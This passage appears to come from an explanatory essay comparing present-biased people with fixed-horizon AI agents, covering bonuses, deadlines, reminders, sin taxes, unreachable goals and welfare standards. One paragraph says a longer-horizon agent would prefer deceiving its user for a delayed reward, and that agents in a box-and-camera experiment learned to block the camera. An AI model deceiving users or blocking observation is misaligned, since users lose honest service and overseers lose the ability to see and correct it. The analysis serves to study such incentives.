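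The two bonuses also differ in how much judgment they leave to the agent. If every investment that costs 10 comes with a bonus of 2.10, the person still turns down any that pays less than 15.80, so she still screens out the bad ones. An AI given a bonus of 10.10 on each investment accepts them all, even one that pays nothing. Whoever sets its bonus therefore has to do the screening, as the overseer does with approval rewards.

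Instead of giving the person a bonus, someone could advance her part of her own 16 and take it back in period 2. An advance of a is worth a − 0.5a to her in period 1, so she needs slightly more than 4. The fixed-episode agent needs slightly more than 10, but it would accept any interest rate because the repayment falls outside its episode.

### Lengthening the horizon

An AI's designer can change its episode length or discount factor directly, but nobody can reset a person's β. Extending the episode to the end of period 2 makes the investment worth +6 to the fixed-episode agent at both dates. Raising γ from 0 to anything above 0.625 makes the one-step agent invest in period 1.

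But the designer chose the short horizon to prevent behavior such as deception. Suppose the agent could also spend 10 in period 1 on misleading its user, for a reward of 40 in period 2. With the short horizon, it refuses both the investment and the deception, but with a longer one it would accept the investment and prefer the deception. In the experiments with boxes and a camera, agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera for much the same reason. A bonus for the investment alone would leave the deception unrewarded, provided the overseer can tell the two apart.

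### Deadlines that people set for themselves

A self-imposed deadline is a mild form of binding. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2001), Ariely and Wertenbroch paid 60 people 10 cents for each error they found in three meaningless texts, and took off a dollar for each day a text was late. People with evenly spaced deadlines found 136 errors on average, those who chose their own found 104, and those with a single deadline at the end found 70. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate but don't choose the best deadlines for themselves.

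The published version became one of the best-known studies of procrastination, but its main result has not replicated. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the experiment with 124 people and twice the pay. About nine in ten of those who could set deadlines did so. The kind of deadline had no detectable effect on errors found, days late or earnings. An earlier run with 120 people gave virtually the same results. A journal published the replication in July 2026.

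Hyndman and Bisin could not get the original instructions, and their participants worked online. Many also dropped out, so even the group with evenly spaced deadlines handed in only 52 percent of the texts. A modest benefit could be hard to see in data like these. But Bisin and Hyndman (2020) had already found the same combination in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*. Their students wanted deadlines but did not complete more work because of them. The finding that people want deadlines looks much more reliable than the finding that deadlines help them.

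Like other commitment devices, a self-imposed deadline makes sense only for an agent that is at least partly sophisticated. A deadline that somebody else sets can work without sophistication, but the penalty must fall within the agent's horizon. In the investment example, a fine for refusing must be due in period 1 and must exceed 2 for the person or 10 for either AI.

Outside deadlines can also help people who merely forget. Altmann, Traxler and Weinschenk (2017) found that patients acted earlier and more often with a relatively tight deadline than with none, and their follow-up evidence pointed to limited memory as a reason.

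### Reminders

A reminder helps an agent that would act if it had the facts in mind. In *Getting to the Top of Mind*, Karlan, McConnell and colleagues (2016) ran field experiments at three banks with clients who had recently opened accounts with a savings commitment. Clients who received reminders were more likely to meet their commitment, especially when the message mentioned both the savings goal and the financial incentive.

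In Karlan and colleagues' model, people pay full attention to everyday spending but overlook some large future expenses, so they can save too little even without present bias. A person with β = 0.8 who remembers the 16 values the investment at −10 + 12.8 = +2.8 in period 1, and she invests. If she forgets the 16, she sees only the cost, and a reminder fixes this. A reminder doesn't help the person with β = 0.5, who remembers the 16 and still prefers to keep her 10, or the fixed-episode agent.

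A reminder can even cause delay if people know it is coming. Suppose doing a task means losing 10 at the time and gaining 30 later, and it can be done today or tomorrow. To a person with β = 0.5, doing it today is worth −10 + 15 = 5, and doing it tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−10 + 30) = 10. If she has only a 40 percent chance of remembering it tomorrow, waiting is worth 4, so she does it today. If someone promises to remind her, she waits. Ericson (2017) shows more generally that reminders people expect can add to procrastination, so a present-biased person may do better with one that surprises her. In his model, naive people expect to finish the task before a reminder would arrive, so they don't set up reminders that would help them a great deal.

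### Pleasures that come with the chore, and taxes on temptation

In *Holding the Hunger Games Hostage at the Gym*, Milkman, Minson and Volpp (2014) tied a pleasure to a chore. They gave some people gripping audiobooks on devices that stayed at the gym. At first, these people went to the gym 51 percent more often than a comparison group. Others, who could keep the audiobooks but were encouraged to listen only at the gym, went 29 percent more often. Both effects faded, particularly after the Thanksgiving break.

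The pleasure is another form of immediate bonus, so it must be worth more than 2 to the person in the investment example and more than 10 to either AI. It must also be unavailable elsewhere. If the gym keeps the audiobook, the remedy can work even when the listener has no insight into herself, but if she has it at home, she must enforce the rule, which takes the self-control she lacked at the start. Many participants seem to have understood this, since 61 percent chose to pay for gym-only access at the end of the study.

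A tax works on choices where the pleasure comes first. Reversing the signs in the investment example gives a case where a cigarette or a bag of chips brings 10 of pleasure in period 1 and 16 of harm in period 2. The person values it at −3 in period 0 and doesn't want it, but in period 1 she values it at +2 and does. A tax of more than 2 at the till stops her, whether or not she knows she has a problem. Stopping an AI that ignores period 2 would take a penalty of more than 10.

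A tax has to suit buyers who enjoy the product to different degrees. A present-biased buyer ignores a share 1 − β of the harm, so a tax of (1 − β) × 16 = 8 makes her act as if she counted all of it. She then buys only if her pleasure exceeds 16. For an AI that ignores the harm entirely, the penalty would have to be the full 16.

The same tax distorts the choices of people who have no present bias. Someone who gets 20 of pleasure and fully counts the 16 of harm would be right to buy, but the tax stops her. In *Optimal Sin Taxes* (2006), O'Donoghue and Rabin show that returning the revenue to consumers can leave everyone better off. The tax leads people with self-control problems to buy less of what harms them, and people without these problems can get back more than they pay because they tend to buy less anyway. The paper's numerical examples suggest that the best tax can be large even when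 relatively few people have self-control problems.

### A goal the agent will never reach

A designer can use the same knowledge to help a present-biased person or to exploit her. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2026) study an agent that works toward a goal over several periods and is rewarded only if it reaches the goal. Making progress x in one period takes effort equal to x raised to a power above 1, so cramming takes more total effort than spreading the work out. The agent discounts with β and δ and is naive. In every period, it chooses the plan with the least discounted effort for the rest of the task, but carries out only the first step.

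Suppose a worker has two periods to make 12 units of progress, and receives a reward of 100 after the second period if she finishes. Making x units of progress in a period takes x² effort, and she has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. In period 1, her best plan is to do 4 units now and 8 in the next period. The effort counts for 16 + 0.5 × 64 = 48 and the reward for 50, so she starts. In period 2, the effort for the remaining 8 units counts for the full 64, but the reward still counts for only 50. She quits and gets no reward for the 4 units she did.

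She would have finished if the goal had been 10. Akagi and Kurashima call a reward "exploitative" if the agent can never obtain it, and they calculate that on longer tasks such a reward can get more work out of the agent than any reachable goal. It is most effective when β is low and δ is high, because the agent has to put off much of the work and still care about a distant reward. They warn that repeated failure could damage people's confidence and their trust in whoever sets the goals, and that the most present-biased people would lose the most.

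An agent that discounts exponentially is safe from this. Akagi and Kurashima show that it either never starts a task or finishes it. A fixed-episode agent that doesn't discount would plan 6 units for each period, at a total cost of 72, and finish. If its episode ended before the reward arrived, it would not start. So the conflict that makes commitment useful to a person also exposes her to a trick that doesn't work on the fixed-episode agent.

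The paper also suggests a kinder intervention, splitting the reward. With β = 0.2, the worker will complete at most about 5.4 units for a single reward of 100. If she gets 50 for reaching a goal in each period, she completes about 3.2 units in each, or 6.3 in total. With β = 0.5, she completes slightly more for the single reward, 10.6 units against 10. Splitting helps an AI only if each part of the reward arrives within its horizon.

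A manager could not safely apply these results yet. Akagi and Kurashima cite field estimates of 0.5 to 0.9 for β and 0.90 to 0.99 for δ, and within that range the best schedule changes a great deal with δ. They ran no experiments. An earlier model by the same group, with continuous time and hyperbolic discounting, implies that unreachable goals never produce more work than reachable ones. It is still unclear why the two models disagree.

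### Who decides that refusing was a mistake?

So far, we have assumed that the refusal in period 1 should be corrected. For the person, the usual argument is that she broke her own plan. Economists who work with β often judge her choices as if β were 1, which makes the investment worth +6. This long-run standard favors her view in period 0 over her view in period 1.

The economist Douglas Bernheim objects that her choices don't show which view is correct. She may be giving in to impulse in period 1, or she may be thinking too abstractly in period 0 and only appreciate what the 10 means to her when she has to give it up. Her willingness to pay for commitment doesn't settle this, because she would pay up to 3 in period 0 to be bound and up to 2 in period 1 to be released.

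Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a more cautious standard. It counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, leaving aside choices based on a misunderstanding. If the investment costs 10 and pays more than 20, she wants it at both dates, so it is good for her. If it pays less than 10, she refuses it at both dates. If it pays 16, her choice depends on the date, so the standard ranks neither option above the other. A government that accepted this standard could not justify a bonus or a tax by saying that the person would otherwise be making a mistake.

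Teaching her about her bias is easier to defend. The naive person expects to invest and then doesn't, so she is wrong about a fact, and correcting her doesn't require anyone to decide which of her preferences should count.

The long-run standard is also more convincing, and Bernheim's objection weaker, when the choice recurs than when it comes only once. Suppose she gets ten such investments, one a month. As with the bundled choices between 100 and 110 dollars, she prefers the patient rule even while she is tempted to refuse the first investment, because taking all ten is worth −2 + 9 × 3 = 25 to her. She would prefer to take none only in the tenth month, when a single investment is left.

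Robert Sugden's objection goes further, because he doubts that there is a right set of preferences to find. *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that behavioral economists treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology, without explaining how this inner agent would arrive at its preferences. Sugden would judge policies by the opportunities they give people to get what they want, whenever they want it, and on this view changing one's mind is not necessarily a failure.

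Save More Tomorrow is acceptable by this standard because employees can leave, and nothing has gone wrong when they do. A tax meant to protect people from their own choices is much harder to justify. But the standard does little to help someone who asks in period 0 to be stopped, because the contract she wants would take away an option she will also want.

The fixed-episode agent's refusal can be a mistake only by the standard of what its designer or user wanted from it. The agent itself never planned to invest, was not wrong about what it would do, and would not have used the opportunity. A user who wanted the 16 has reason to complain, but a designer who ended the episode after period 1 to stop the agent from planning ahead got what she intended, and the loss of 6 follows from that choice.

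A designer's purpose is a reasonable standard for a tool but a bad one for a person, because the unreachable goal may serve an employer's purpose very well while the worker puts in 16 units of effort and gets no pay.

The dispute about people also arises when an AI invests on someone's behalf. Suppose the person with β = 0.5 tells her assistant in period 0 to make the investment, then in period 1 to cancel it. The assistant should go ahead by the long-run standard and cancel by Sugden's, while Bernheim and Rangel's standard gives no answer. The designer could have the assistant ask her in period 0 whether the instruction should be final. A sophisticated person would say yes, but a naive one would see no reason to.
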